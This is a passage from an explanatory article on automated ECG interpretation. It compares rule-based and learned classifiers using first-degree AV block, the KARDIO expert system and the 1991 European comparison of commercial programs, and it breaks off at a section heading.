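# Rule-based and learned interpretation of medical signals: what explicit knowledge bases give clinicians and what they cost

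## How computers interpret physiological signals

A physiological signal is a record of bodily activity over time, such as the electrical rhythms of the brain or the heart rate of a fetus during labour. The electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin, was an early target for automation. In 1957, Hubert Pipberger began a project at the US Veterans Administration that used a digital computer to find and measure the waves of the ECG. According to Jenkins's *Automated Electrocardiography and Arrhythmia Monitoring* (1983), commercial services in the United States processed more than 200,000 ECGs by computer in 1970 alone.

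A program that interprets physiological signals gets its medical knowledge from one of two main sources. The first is a knowledge base, in which people write down rules, patterns or a model of the organ in a form that both a person and a program can read. A rule-based program then applies those criteria to measurements of the signal. The second is a large set of recordings that doctors have labelled. Engineers fit a decision procedure to these recordings to produce a learned classifier. The usual argument for written knowledge is that it helps clinicians with oversight, which means checking the program's output, accepting it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The usual argument for learned classifiers is that they are more accurate.

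### One heartbeat

Each normal heartbeat starts as an electrical impulse in the sinoatrial node, the heart's pacemaker. The impulse spreads through the atria, the two upper chambers, and makes them contract. It then reaches the atrioventricular (AV) node, which delays it briefly before fast-conducting fibres carry it to the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the body and lungs. On the ECG, activation of the atria appears as a low, rounded bump called the P wave. Activation of the ventricles produces the tall, narrow QRS complex, and their recovery produces the T wave. A standard ECG shows the same few beats in twelve leads, which are views of the heart from different directions.

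Much of the diagnosis depends on timing. The RR interval, from one QRS peak to the next, gives the heart rate and its regularity. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and *AICRN* (2025) links a long QT interval to a risk of arrhythmia. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, so it includes the pause at the AV node. A Brazilian cardiology guideline, *III SBC Guidelines on the Analysis and Issuance of Electrocardiographic Reports*, gives its normal range as 120 to 200 milliseconds (ms). In an adult with a heart rate between 60 and 90, a longer PR interval is first-degree AV block, also called first-degree heart block. *Simulation of Cardiac Arrhythmias Using a 2D Heterogeneous Whole Heart Model* notes that "block" is a misnomer, because every impulse still gets through, though late.

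### From voltage to diagnosis

The electrodes pick up a few thousandths of a volt. The machine amplifies this voltage, samples it, typically 500 times a second, and filters out interference before looking for the beats. A common method, which Jenkins describes, is to subtract each sample from the next and look for places where the voltage changes faster than a preset limit. The QRS complex is steep and easy to detect this way. P and T waves are lower and slower, so the program searches for them between QRS complexes, where noise can look like a wave and an overlapping T wave can obscure a P wave.

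After finding where each wave begins and ends, the program measures heights, widths and intervals. An IBM program from the late 1960s took 288 such measurements from the twelve ECG leads. The program then interprets the ECG from these measurements, so its interpretation can be no better than they are. When the Mayo Clinic and IBM compared their program with physicians on 6,162 ECGs in the early 1970s, missed P waves outnumbered all other detection and measurement errors combined.

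The chain is still in use. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* (2026) describes a device that rejects poor-quality recordings, measures the rest and passes the results to a rule-based interpretation engine.

### First-degree block, by rule and by network

A rule-based program marks the start of the P wave and the start of the QRS complex, then measures the time between them, which is the PR interval. If the interval is 212 ms, the program compares it with the 200 ms threshold and prints "first-degree AV block". Sau and Ng (2023) use this example in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* to illustrate traditional computer interpretation.

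A deep neural network works from the raw signal, without taking measurements first. *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) describes one trained on more than two million ECGs from a telehealth service in Brazil. The network takes 4,096 samples from each lead and passes them through layers of arithmetic, with weights fitted to the labelled examples. It outputs six numbers between 0 and 1, one for each abnormality it was trained to detect. For our patient, the number for first-degree block might be 0.83. If the threshold is 0.4, the program reports the block. People tend to read 0.83 as a probability, but someone has to check that about 83 of every 100 ECGs with that score really have the condition before it can be read that way.

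With the rule, a clinician can measure the PR interval on the trace with a ruler and compare it with the machine's figure. If the two disagree, a wave has been marked in the wrong place. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70-year-old woman in atrial fibrillation whose ECG a hospital machine reported as normal rhythm with first-degree block. Fibrillating atria produce no P waves, so there was no PR interval to be prolonged, and a reader who looks for the P wave will find the mistake.

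A clinician can also check the network's label by measuring the PR interval, because the label has a definition that anyone can apply to the trace. But the clinician can't find out where the network went wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues had a cardiologist review the network's errors. Of the six errors on first-degree block, the cardiologist attributed three to the measurement of an interval and two to noise, and could not explain the other. Across all six conditions, most of the interval errors were borderline cases, which the researchers explain by the network's failure to encode a sharp cutoff. A rule-based program applies an explicit cutoff, so it cannot fail in that way if its measurement is correct.

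A saliency map, which marks the parts of a signal that most influenced a classifier's output, recovers some of this. *IECG* (2026) gives the example of an ECG with both first-degree block and a block in the left ventricle's conduction system. The network's map highlights the widened QRS complexes and the long PR intervals, although the reference annotations had marked only the QRS complexes. It is reassuring that the network used relevant parts of the signal, but the map doesn't give the clinician a PR measurement to compare with the 200 ms threshold. Sau and Ng think such maps are better at showing that a network focused on the wrong thing than at explaining its decision. They cite networks for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays, many of which relied on irrelevant features, such as a marker outside the lungs that showed the patient had needed a portable machine.

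### What the rule leaves out of sight

The rule is less transparent than it looks, because the figure of 212 ms comes from a procedure that the clinician never sees. Kligfield, Badilini and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of automated interval measurements by widely used algorithms in digital electrocardiographs*, ran programs from seven makers on the same 800 ECGs. The programs' average PR intervals differed by only 0.2 to 3.6 ms, but the gaps were much wider on some individual ECGs. In a few cases a program could not measure the PR interval, even though a reviewer had removed every tracing without an identifiable P wave. A gap of three milliseconds matters little for most patients, but it can change the diagnosis for a patient whose PR interval is near 200 ms.

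Huynh, Tran and Tran (2026), in *An ECG–PPG Physiological Signal Emulator for Calibration and Validation*, fed artificial heartbeats to a commercial machine and changed the height of the waves but not their timing. The machine's average PR reading still fell, from about 197 ms to 194 and then 192, as the waves got taller. They suspect that the machine placed the start of the QRS complex earlier in taller beats, but could not confirm this because they did not have access to the maker's algorithm. *The development and validation of an easy to use automatic QT-interval algorithm* notes that users often cannot get the details of the algorithms in their own ECG machines, so clinicians may be unable to check even a program that consists entirely of written rules.

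*Prolonged PR interval and incidence of atrial fibrillation* calls the 200 ms threshold for a prolonged PR interval "an arbitrary number" that takes no account of age. In that study of patients with implanted cardiac devices, atrial fibrillation, admission for heart failure and death became steadily more common as the PR interval lengthened, and the rate was already significantly higher from 190 ms. Nothing in the body changes at 200 ms, but because the rule is written down, a cardiologist can at least see the convention and dispute it.

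The network's training data contain the same convention. To clean their labels, Ribeiro and colleagues combined the cardiologists' reports with the output of a rule-based program from the University of Glasgow, and among the disputed cases they rejected diagnoses of first-degree block with a PR interval below 190 ms. The two cardiologists who labelled the test ECGs could see the Glasgow program's measurements, but their agreement, after allowing for chance, was still lower on first-degree block than on any of the other five conditions. A written rule therefore helped determine which ECGs the network classifies as showing a block, and the clinician who receives its score has no way of knowing that.

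### A scale from rules to deep networks

A decision tree written by cardiologists, at one end of the scale, is a series of yes-or-no tests on measurements. In Jenkins's example, a QRS deflection above a certain height in a chest lead results in a diagnosis of left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber.

With statistical classifiers, people still choose which features to measure, but the weights are fitted to data. In 1967 Klingeman and Pipberger used a weighted combination of eight wave heights to separate normal ECGs from ones with hypertrophy, and classified about 84% correctly. Bayesian programs of the same period also took account of how common each condition was in the population, so the same trace could receive a different diagnosis in a different clinic. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* (Ramanathan and Trayanova,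 2026) groups these classifiers with rules because in both a person can trace the decision back to specific intervals, heights or thresholds. That seems less true of larger classifiers such as random forests. Their inputs have familiar names, but nobody at the bedside traces a decision through the votes of hundreds of decision trees fitted to data.

Deep networks that take the raw signal as input are the furthest from rule-based interpretation. Training determines their features as well as their weights, and according to Ramanathan and Trayanova, these features often match nothing a clinician could point to on the trace.

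Hybrid systems use both approaches in one chain. Some combine hand-chosen features with learned ones. Others could use a network to take a measurement and then apply a rule to the result. In *Direct Reconstruction of High-Fidelity Electrocardiogram Signals From Vector-Based PDF Files*, a network estimated the PR interval with an average error of about 7 ms, better than a rule-based tool on the same task. If the 200 ms rule were applied to that estimate, the final step would be easy to follow, but the measurement, which is the step most likely to go wrong, would still come from a network.

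Systems that interpret physiological signals range from symbolic to statistical. Symbolic systems store knowledge as statements a person can read, such as "PR above 200 ms", and statistical systems store it as numbers fitted to data. Most systems combine the two. The limits in rules generally come from population measurements, and the labels used to train neural networks come from definitions that cardiologists wrote. Abductive interpretation, which looks for the set of hypotheses about the heart that best explains the signal, is closer to the symbolic end.

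Where a system sits on the scale also affects its coverage, the range of conditions or patients for which it can give a correct answer at all. A rule-based program covers what somebody has written a rule for, while a learned classifier covers what somebody has labelled often enough for the fitting to work. Ribeiro and colleagues' network had six labels. *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2025) describes a 66-label successor from the same telehealth service.

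### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People who call a program interpretable may be claiming that a person can trace the steps it took from the signal to the diagnosis, that clinicians detect its errors more often when they can see those steps, or that patients have better outcomes.

Clinicians may not look at a program's reasoning even when it is shown. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the visible evidence contradicts it, also affects the use of traceable programs, and Kraik and colleagues worry about it especially for young, inexperienced doctors. Catching an error also doesn't always help the patient. First-degree block, for example, is often harmless, so a doctor who removes a false diagnosis of it from the report may not change anything for the patient.

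Patients may also do better with a program whose reasoning nobody can trace. Sau and Ng report the argument that doctors already use many treatments whose mechanisms they do not understand, because trials support them, and that it is odd to hold software to a higher standard. They ask for only some explainability. They also noted in 2023 that nobody had yet shown that AI-enabled ECGs improve clinical outcomes, so the evidence did not yet support comparing them with well-tested treatments.

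Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Inspecting the program shows whether a person can trace its reasoning. Testing whether clinicians catch errors requires an experiment that shows them wrong outputs, and testing whether patients do better requires a trial that follows them. Five questions therefore apply to each case below: whether a person could trace the reasoning, whether clinicians caught more errors, whether patients did better, how accurate the system was, and how much it covered.

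### Measuring accuracy

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their network on 827 ECGs, of which 28 had first-degree block according to the cardiologists. The rates they published correspond to these counts:

| | Block present | Block absent |
|---|---|---|
| Network reports block | 26 | 4 |
| Network does not report block | 2 | 795 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the program finds, here 26 of 28, or 93%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, 795 of 799, or 99.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of its positive calls that are right, 26 of 30, or 87%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it is low if either is low. Here it is 0.90.

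Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead badly when a condition is rare. In *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues (2026) gave 70 ECG images to general-purpose language models from the summer of 2025. Nine of the images showed first-degree block, and no model found more than two of them. A program that always answered "no" would have found none of the nine but still been right on 61 of the 70 images, an accuracy of 87%.

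Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. First-degree block made up 3.4% of Ribeiro and colleagues' test set but only 1.5% of the ECGs they used for training. At 1.5%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would fall from 87% to about 74%, and the share of positive results that are false alarms would rise from 13% to about 26%.

All these figures apply to a single threshold. At a lower threshold, the program finds more cases but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate among non-cases for every possible threshold. A rule has such a curve too, because its cutoff can also be moved, for example by lowering a PR cutoff from 220 ms to 180 ms. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen ECG with the condition gets a higher score than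 a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A high AUROC does not show how many findings a network will miss or how many of its positive calls will be wrong, because both also depend on the thresholds chosen. Abreu and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.983, pooled over its 66 diagnoses, on 8,475 test ECGs. With thresholds chosen to give the best F1, it found 80% of the abnormalities and other findings on those ECGs, and 63% of its positive calls were right. With thresholds chosen by another standard method, it found 95%, but only 23% of its positive calls were right. For three rare diagnoses, the network found no cases when it used the thresholds that had given the best F1 on earlier data.

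## KARDIO: deriving diagnostic rules from a model of the heart

KARDIO was an expert system, a program that applies a knowledge base to problems that normally require a specialist, in this case diagnosing arrhythmias (disorders of the heart's rhythm). Computer scientists at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana began the project in 1982 with cardiologists from the city's University Medical Centre. Developers usually built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. In their book *Kardio*, Bratko, Mozetič and Lavrač (1989) present a method for building knowledge bases too complex for interviews to produce. They wrote a model of the heart's electrical system and had a computer derive the diagnostic rules from it.

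### Several disorders at once

The interviews worked well for single disorders. Mozetič, Bratko and Lavrač reported in *An Experiment in Automatic Synthesis of Expert Knowledge through Qualitative Modelling* (1983) that they needed about three months with cardiologists to describe how each of 26 simple arrhythmias appears on the ECG. But a patient can have several arrhythmias at once, and there were more than a hundred thousand conceivable combinations. These were too many to tabulate by hand, and the medical literature had no systematic account of them.

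The team also could not get the ECG of a combination of disorders by adding up the ECGs of its parts, because one disorder can hide or change the signs of another. Atrial fibrillation, for instance, hides first-degree AV block because it leaves no PR interval to measure. In *Diagnostic Efficiency of Deep and Surface Knowledge in KARDIO* (1990), Mozetič wrote that the knowledge base was hard to write directly, mainly because the textbooks did not describe complicated combinations and no simple rule derived their ECGs from those of the single disorders.

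### The model

The model represents the heart as an electrical network with four types of component. Generators produce impulses. Conductors pass impulses on and may delay or block them. Summators merge impulses that arrive at the same place, and projectors turn the result into features of the ECG.

The model is qualitative. Its variables take values such as "regular" or "between 100 and 250 per minute", and it contains no voltages. Mozetič and colleagues chose this approach partly because physiologists mostly describe the heart in such terms, and partly because a numerical model would have needed values for each patient that nobody could measure in practice.

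In KARDIO's model, seven parts of the heart can each be in a normal or an abnormal state. Five are generators of impulses: the sinoatrial node, a focus elsewhere in the atria, a focus in the junction between atria and ventricles, and two in the ventricles, one for sustained rhythms and one for extra beats. The other two are conductors, the AV node and the bundle branches, which carry impulses to the left and right ventricles. In a healthy heart, the sinoatrial node sets the pace, both conductors work normally and the other four generators are silent. An arrhythmia is any other combination of states.

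The ECG description has ten features. Seven describe the regular beats: the rhythm, the shape and rate of the P waves, their relation to the QRS complexes, the PR interval, and the shape and rate of the QRS complexes. The other three describe the P wave, PR interval and QRS complex of any extra beats.

One state of the heart can produce several ECG descriptions, usually because of the summators. For example, an extra impulse from the junction spreads down to the ventricles and back up to the atria. The P wave may come just before the QRS complex, disappear inside it or follow it, depending on which chambers the impulse reaches first. The model has no exact timings, so it generates all three possibilities.

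### One ECG, two diagnoses

Mozetič works through a patient whose ECG has this description:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Rhythm | regular |
| P wave | abnormal |
| Rate of P waves | 100–250 per minute |
| Relation of P to QRS | a QRS complex after every P wave |
| PR interval | shortened |
| QRS complex | normal |
| Rate of QRS complexes | 100–250 per minute |
| P wave of extra beats | abnormal |
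| PR interval of extra beats | P wave comes after the QRS complex |
| QRS complex of extra beats | normal |

The abnormal P wave means the sinoatrial node is not driving the heart. The normal QRS complex rules out a ventricular rhythm and a fault in the bundle branches. It also rules out Wolff–Parkinson–White (WPW) syndrome, in which an extra pathway activates part of the ventricles early and widens the complex.

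The shortened PR interval has two possible explanations. The patient may have Lown–Ganong–Levine (LGL) syndrome, in which impulses reach the ventricles without the usual delay at the AV node. Or the AV node may be normal, and the impulse may have started at an abnormal place in the atria and had a shorter distance to travel. The rate then suggests atrial tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts at such a place, and the late P waves in the extra beats suggest that those beats started in the AV junction.

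Two diagnoses therefore remain, and KARDIO reports both: atrial tachycardia with junctional extra beats, and the same combination with LGL syndrome. Mozetič argues that a physician needs to know about both because the second is potentially more dangerous and might need different treatment. If the program printed only the more likely diagnosis, the doctor would not learn that the ECG alone can't distinguish between them.

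### From 30 disorders to 140,966 pairs

To build the knowledge base, the team used constraints on the heart's state to rule out most combinations of simple arrhythmias, then ran the model on the rest and stored the resulting ECG descriptions. For example, two generators that each sustain a rhythm can coexist only if a complete conduction block separates them. In the first version, the constraints allowed 85 of the 253 possible pairs of arrhythmias, but only 73 of the 33,649 possible groups of five. Mozetič and colleagues concede that the heart can sometimes be in a state that the constraints forbid. They left those states out because the ordinary ECG doesn't show them and physicians never consider them, so the model's coverage depends partly on medical custom.

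*KARDIO-E*, a 1985 description of the diagnostic program by Lavrač, Bratko and colleagues, reports that the first version covered 587 arrhythmias built from 25 simple ones. The team then added five simple arrhythmias, corrected the model and adjusted the language of the ECG descriptions. In the revised model, the seven parts of the heart could take 79,380 combinations of states, of which the constraints admitted 2,419 as arrhythmias, roughly four times as many as before. Simulation produced 140,966 pairs of arrhythmias and ECG descriptions, which the program stored as 8,314 rules.

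Each arrhythmia in the second version has an average of 58 ECG descriptions, far more than anyone would write out or check by hand. This is probably partly because the full system used between 7 and 19 features per description, a range that would fit a scheme in which each kind of extra beat adds three features of its own.

### Fast rules and readable ones

The model can easily derive an ECG from the state of the heart, but diagnosis requires working backwards from the ECG. At each summator, a program working backwards has to choose which two impulses combined to produce the output, and a wrong choice often becomes apparent only much later. Mozetič found it quicker to simulate every arrhythmia in turn and keep those that matched the ECG, but even that was slow.

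One remedy was to look up the ECG in the stored table of pairs. This was fast, but the full table took up more than 5 megabytes, a lot in the 1980s, so the team compressed it with a learning program called NEWGEM. For each value of each ECG feature, NEWGEM searched for the shortest description of the heart states that could produce that value and no other. This took 40 hours of computing and shrank the table to 25 kilobytes. KARDIO's compact rules were therefore machine-learned, although from examples generated by simulated hearts rather than patients.

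Another remedy was to write the model at four levels of detail. The top level has a single ECG feature, the QRS rate, and three diagnoses: slow, normal and fast. The program finds the diagnosis that fits at that level and examines only its refinements at the next. For the patient above, it goes from tachycardia to supraventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from above the ventricles), to atrial tachycardia, and then to the two full diagnoses. It also tries junctional tachycardia, which fits at the third level, but drops it when no detailed version matches all ten features. A doctor can follow this search step by step and stop at whatever level is useful.

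Mozetič compared the four forms of knowledge on a smaller model with 943 arrhythmias and 3,096 distinct ECG descriptions. *Improving Diagnostic Efficiency in KARDIO* (Mozetič and Pfahringer, 1992) repeated the comparison on another computer set-up and added a version of the model that tracks which combinations of values remain possible, so it abandons bad guesses early.

| Form of knowledge | Space, 1990 (KB) | Seconds per ECG, 1990 | Seconds per ECG, 1992 |
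|---|---|---|---|
| Model at one level, every arrhythmia simulated | 15 | 50.35 | 1.06 |
| Model at four levels | 45 | 2.67 | 0.098 |
| Model with early pruning of guesses | – | – | 0.096 |
| Full table of arrhythmia–ECG pairs | 750 | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Compressed rules | 25 | 0.55 | 0.077 |

Both papers recommend the compressed rules as the best compromise between space and speed. Both also report that some of the rules are simple and have a clear medical meaning, but many are "too complex to be easy to understand". They conclude that the model offers better explanations. Its drawback in 1990 was speed, since the four-level model took about five times as long as the rules. By 1992 the difference was about two hundredths of a second, too small for a doctor to notice.

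The rules all use the same if-then format. One of the simple ones concerns third-degree AV block, in which no impulse from the atria reaches the ventricles. Lavrač and Mozetič compare it with two textbook descriptions in *Second generation knowledge acquisition methods and their application to medicine*. According to the rule, the QRS complexes are regular and independent of the P waves. The textbook descriptions include these features but also a slow ventricular rate, which one of them gives as 20 to 60 beats a minute. The rule omits the rate, presumably because it has to hold for every combination that includes the block, and the model allows the block together with a fast ventricular rhythm.

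The rule for a shortened PR interval is harder to read, even though it is one of the examples Mozetič chose to print. It has two alternatives. In the first, the patient has WPW or LGL syndrome and the atria are neither fluttering nor fibrillating. In the second, four parts of the heart must each be in a particular state or one of a few states. To reach a diagnosis, the program intersects ten such rules, one for each feature, and then removes the impossible heart states. A reader with enough time could trace all of it, so the system is interpretable in the first of the three senses described earlier. But a cardiologist on a ward round might not see at a glance why the answer is right.

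Keravnou, reviewing the KARDIO book in *Book reviews*, explains that the generated rules are often more complicated than the textbook ones because they spell out conditions that a textbook leaves to the reader's background knowledge. A human author can write "the PR interval is short" and trust a cardiologist to know when that doesn't apply. Keravnou thinks that spelling out even some of this background can be useful. She also points out that KARDIO uses its model only as a "stepping stone" to the rules, and that the program that makes the diagnosis is an ordinary expert system. She contrasts this with a design Steels specified in 1986, in which the rules supply a quick answer and the model stays available to explain it or to take over when the rules fail.

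### "Why not my diagnosis?"

KARDIO-E, the program that doctors could use, started with all 587 arrhythmias as candidates. The user chose a value for each ECG feature from a menu, and the program ruled out every arrhythmia that could not produce the ECG described. Mozetič and colleagues expected a few diagnoses to remain, and a second stage would rank them using clinical information about the patient.

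A doctor who disagreed with the result could name another diagnosis and ask why the program had excluded it. According to Lavrač and colleagues, the program listed the ECG features that ruled the diagnosis out. If the diagnosis was a combination of arrhythmias that was impossible on any ECG, the program instead showed the constraints in the heart model that excluded it.

Suppose a doctor reads the ECG in the example above as sinus tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the sinoatrial node, the heart's normal pacemaker. Under KARDIO's published rules, an abnormal P wave requires a silent sinoatrial node, so the program would give the P wave as a reason for excluding sinus tachycardia. The doctor can recheck the P wave and either accept the exclusion or correct the entry. This is much more useful for settling a disagreement than a network's score of 0.83, because it narrows the dispute to something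 visible on the trace. For a diagnosis the rules had not excluded, the team could also rerun the model and display the chain of events from the abnormal impulse to the ECG.

However, a single mismatched feature removes a diagnosis even if the other nine fit, so one wrong entry can eliminate the right answer. The user can enter "unknown" for a doubtful feature. The program then doesn't use that feature to eliminate any diagnosis, and the list of candidates may be longer. Because the doctor supplies the features, the explanation shows whether the doctor's diagnosis is consistent with the doctor's reading of the ECG. It can't reveal that the reading is wrong unless the doctor goes back to the trace. Lavrač and colleagues did not test whether doctors who saw these explanations caught more errors.

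### What the cardiologists estimated

Three cardiologists tested the first version on 36 cases from clinical practice, comparing the program's diagnoses with their own. Lavrač and colleagues don't give the rate of agreement, but they report that the comparison exposed "several deficiencies", which led to the second version. Thirty-six cases are too few to establish reliability. Even if the program had made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 8%.

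Two cardiologists then estimated that the second version would correctly identify about 95% of the rhythm disturbances on ECGs from an unselected population, such as people having routine check-ups. For patients referred to a cardiologist by their family doctors, they estimated 75%. They considered this equal to the performance of a specialist in internal medicine who was highly skilled at reading ECGs but not a cardiologist.

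These figures are expert opinion, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues counted their network's right and wrong answers. They also did not describe the program in use, because KARDIO-E was still running on the first knowledge base when the paper appeared. The paper credits the estimates to Anton Grad and Bojan Čerček, cardiologists who had worked on KARDIO and co-wrote the paper. The gap between the two estimates is still believable, because referred patients have more of the complicated arrhythmias. By the cardiologists' estimate, the program would fail on a quarter of those patients' cases.

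Lavrač and colleagues proposed using KARDIO-E to screen routine ECGs and pick out the patients who needed a cardiologist. They described it as reliable at excluding ECGs that needed no attention, but gave no sensitivity or specificity. They left the final diagnosis to the cardiologist, who would also know the patient's history and condition. The program had a more modest use in teaching, where it gave students random ECG descriptions to interpret and drew matching artificial traces.

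### A person had to read the ECG first

KARDIO worked from a symbolic description of the ECG, which somebody had to produce by reading the trace. Later systems such as Construe avoid this step by starting from the raw signal. The team had originally meant to work from the ECG curve, according to Keravnou, and in 1985 it still planned to connect KARDIO-E to a commercial ECG analyser.

Automating KARDIO's input would have been difficult. Lavrač and colleagues wrote that commercial systems could distinguish around ten diagnoses, partly because the machines had trouble recognising P waves. KARDIO's wide coverage depended on P waves. Four of the seven features of a regular beat concern the P wave or its timing, and a human reader supplied all of them.

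*Kardio and Calicot* (Fromont, Hernandez and colleagues, 2003), a study by an outside group, compared KARDIO's rules for three rhythms with those of Calicot, a French system designed for descriptions that a signal-processing program could produce. For one of the three, left bundle branch block, a failure of conduction to the left ventricle that widens the QRS complex, KARDIO needed thirteen patterns, while Calicot needed one.

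On simulated ECGs with detailed descriptions, KARDIO's rules correctly identified 20 cases of left bundle branch block and missed nine, with no false alarms. Calicot found 22 of the 29 cases but also raised 705 false alarms, mostly because it could not distinguish left bundle branch block from right. KARDIO avoided those false alarms because its input language has separate values for left-sided and right-sided patterns of QRS widening, so whoever enters the left-sided value has already done most of the diagnosis.

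Fromont and colleagues then reduced KARDIO's language to what signal processing could deliver at the time, so any QRS complex of unusual shape was described only as "abnormal". On real recordings the rules still found all 2,006 episodes of left bundle branch block, but they also reported it 1,432 times when the rhythm was something else. Most of KARDIO's precision on this diagnosis had therefore come from the person describing the ECG. The scoring was also generous, since in many cases the researchers gave KARDIO credit when the right answer was only one of several it had listed.

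KARDIO could name thousands of rhythm combinations, many of them rare, but it could not diagnose some conditions even from a perfect description. Its model covers only the heart's electrical activity, so Lavrač and colleagues excluded diagnoses such as myocardial infarction (a heart attack, in which heart muscle dies from lack of blood).

In 1983 the team wrote that cardiologists had verified the generated knowledge, but Mozetič (1992) warned in *KARDIO*, a page offering the software to other researchers, that expert cardiologists did not all agree that the model was correct. An error in the model is more serious than an error in a single handwritten rule, because simulation can copy it into thousands of arrhythmia–ECG pairs. It is also easier to repair, since the team can correct the model once and generate the pairs again, as it did after the trial on 36 cases. Lavrač and Mozetič recommend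 comparing the generated rules with what experts already believe, and note that a mismatch may be the experts' mistake.

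## Commercial ECG programs: the European comparison of 1991 and hospital comparisons since

By the 1980s hospitals could buy machines that, unlike KARDIO, analyzed the ECG trace directly and printed a diagnosis within a few minutes. Some used rule-based programs and others used statistical classifiers, so researchers could test both kinds on the same patients and count the errors.

### Two designs

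Kors (1992), who helped develop the Dutch rule-based program MEANS, describes both designs in *Expert Knowledge for Computerized ECG Interpretation*. Rule-based programs usually consist of decision trees. One test Kors gives as an example is whether the Q wave lasts more than 20 ms in at least two of the leads II, III and aVF.

The Q wave is a downward dip at the start of the QRS complex. These three leads view the heart from below, and dead muscle in its lower wall can widen the dip, so the criterion helps to find an inferior myocardial infarction. A patient whose Q waves last 26, 22 and 15 ms meets it. If the second Q wave lasted 19 ms, the patient would not meet it, although the heart would be practically the same.

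A commercial program has many such trees, often one or more for each disease and others for diseases that interact. It also has rules that suppress one diagnosis when another is present. If it grades its diagnoses as "probable" or "possible", each grade needs its own branches.

For a statistical program, developers collect ECGs from patients with known diagnoses and estimate how the measurements are distributed in each disease. The program then applies Bayes' rule to each new patient:

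P(Dᵢ | x) = fᵢ(x) Pᵢ / [f₁(x) P₁ + f₂(x) P₂ + …]

Here x is the patient's list of measurements, fᵢ(x) is how densely patients with disease Dᵢ cluster around those measurements, and Pᵢ is how common the disease is where the machine is used. The program reports the disease with the highest probability.

Suppose a patient has either an old infarction or a healthy heart, and the patient's ECG measurements are four times as common after an infarction as in a healthy heart. In a clinic where half the patients have had an infarction, the probability that this patient has had one is 80%. In a screening programme where 2% have had one, it is about 7.5%, and the program reports a healthy heart. Only the values of P, the prior probability of each diagnosis, have to change when the program moves to a new setting, which Kors counts as an advantage over rules.

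The MEANS team chose rules for two reasons. They could not collect the very large database of confirmed cases that a statistical program needs, and they wanted to be able to explain to cardiologists why the program had reached a particular classification. Being able to explain classifications is the usual argument for written knowledge, but Kors also describes how poorly this worked in practice. A programmer had to translate the cardiologist's reasoning into code, and the result was "a sealed book to the average cardiologist", who could not check the translation. Even an expert might not see how a complex program had reached a diagnosis.

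Kors and colleagues therefore built a language called DTL, in which cardiologists could write the trees themselves, run an ECG through them step by step and change a threshold on the spot. But DTL was for people improving the program, and doctors on the ward saw only the printout. Some programs printed the main criteria an ECG had met. However, in *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*, a review for Alberta's health authorities, Corabian (2002) still listed the lack of reasons on printed reports among the technology's limitations.

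### Nine programs, eight cardiologists and 1,220 patients

According to Corabian, most evaluations before 1990 took a cardiologist's reading as the right answer and used different collections of ECGs, so their results were hard to compare. The European Community sponsored the Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography (CSE) project to provide a shared test. Its investigators assembled 1,220 patients whose diagnoses rested on evidence other than the ECG. Such evidence can come from cardiac catheterisation, ultrasound, blood enzymes or autopsy. Three cardiologists checked the clinical information for every case.

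Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991), in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on these patients' ECGs. The programs and the cardiologists had only the ECG and each patient's age and sex. Seven programs were rule-based (Marquette, Hewlett-Packard, Medis, Nagoya, Glasgow, Padova and MEANS), and two, from Hannover and Leuven, were statistical. Willems had developed the Leuven program, but the developers of several rule-based programs were also co-authors.

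| Clinical diagnosis | Patients | Programs, median (%) | Cardiologists, median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 382 | 91.3 | 96.0 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 183 | 56.6 | 63.9 |
| Right ventricular hypertrophy | 55 | 31.8 | 46.6 |
| Hypertrophy of both ventricles | 53 | – | – |
| Anterior infarction | 170 | 77.1 | 84.9 |
| Inferior infarction | 273 | 58.8 | 71.7 |
| Anterior and inferior infarction | 73 | – | – |
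| Infarction and hypertrophy | 31 | – | – |
| Total accuracy | 1,220 | 69.7 | 76.3 |

The figures for the four diseases are sensitivities, and the 91.3% and 96.0% are median specificities. Willems and colleagues describe these two specificities as percentages of ECGs "correctly classified", which is easy to misread as overall accuracy. At those rates, the program would report a disease in about 33 of the 382 controls and the cardiologist in about 15.

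The programs' total accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower than the cardiologists'. Both totals depend on the mix of patients, more than two-thirds of whom had one of the diseases. Among mostly healthy people, total accuracy would be closer to the specificities. The cardiologists also missed more than half the cases of right ventricular hypertrophy, so some of the programs' errors probably reflect the limits of the ECG.

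The programs differed greatly from one another, which the medians do not show. Corabian compares the program that had the best overall results with an average cardiologist. The program identified 82.1% of infarctions and 67.0% of hypertrophies, while the cardiologist identified 79.1% and 59.9%. But it recognised only 91.5% of the controls, against the cardiologist's 94%. The program may have reported disease more readily, which is the tradeoff a ROC curve describes. MEANS, one of the rule-based programs, recognised significantly more of the controls than the average cardiologist did.

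### Why the statistical programs did better

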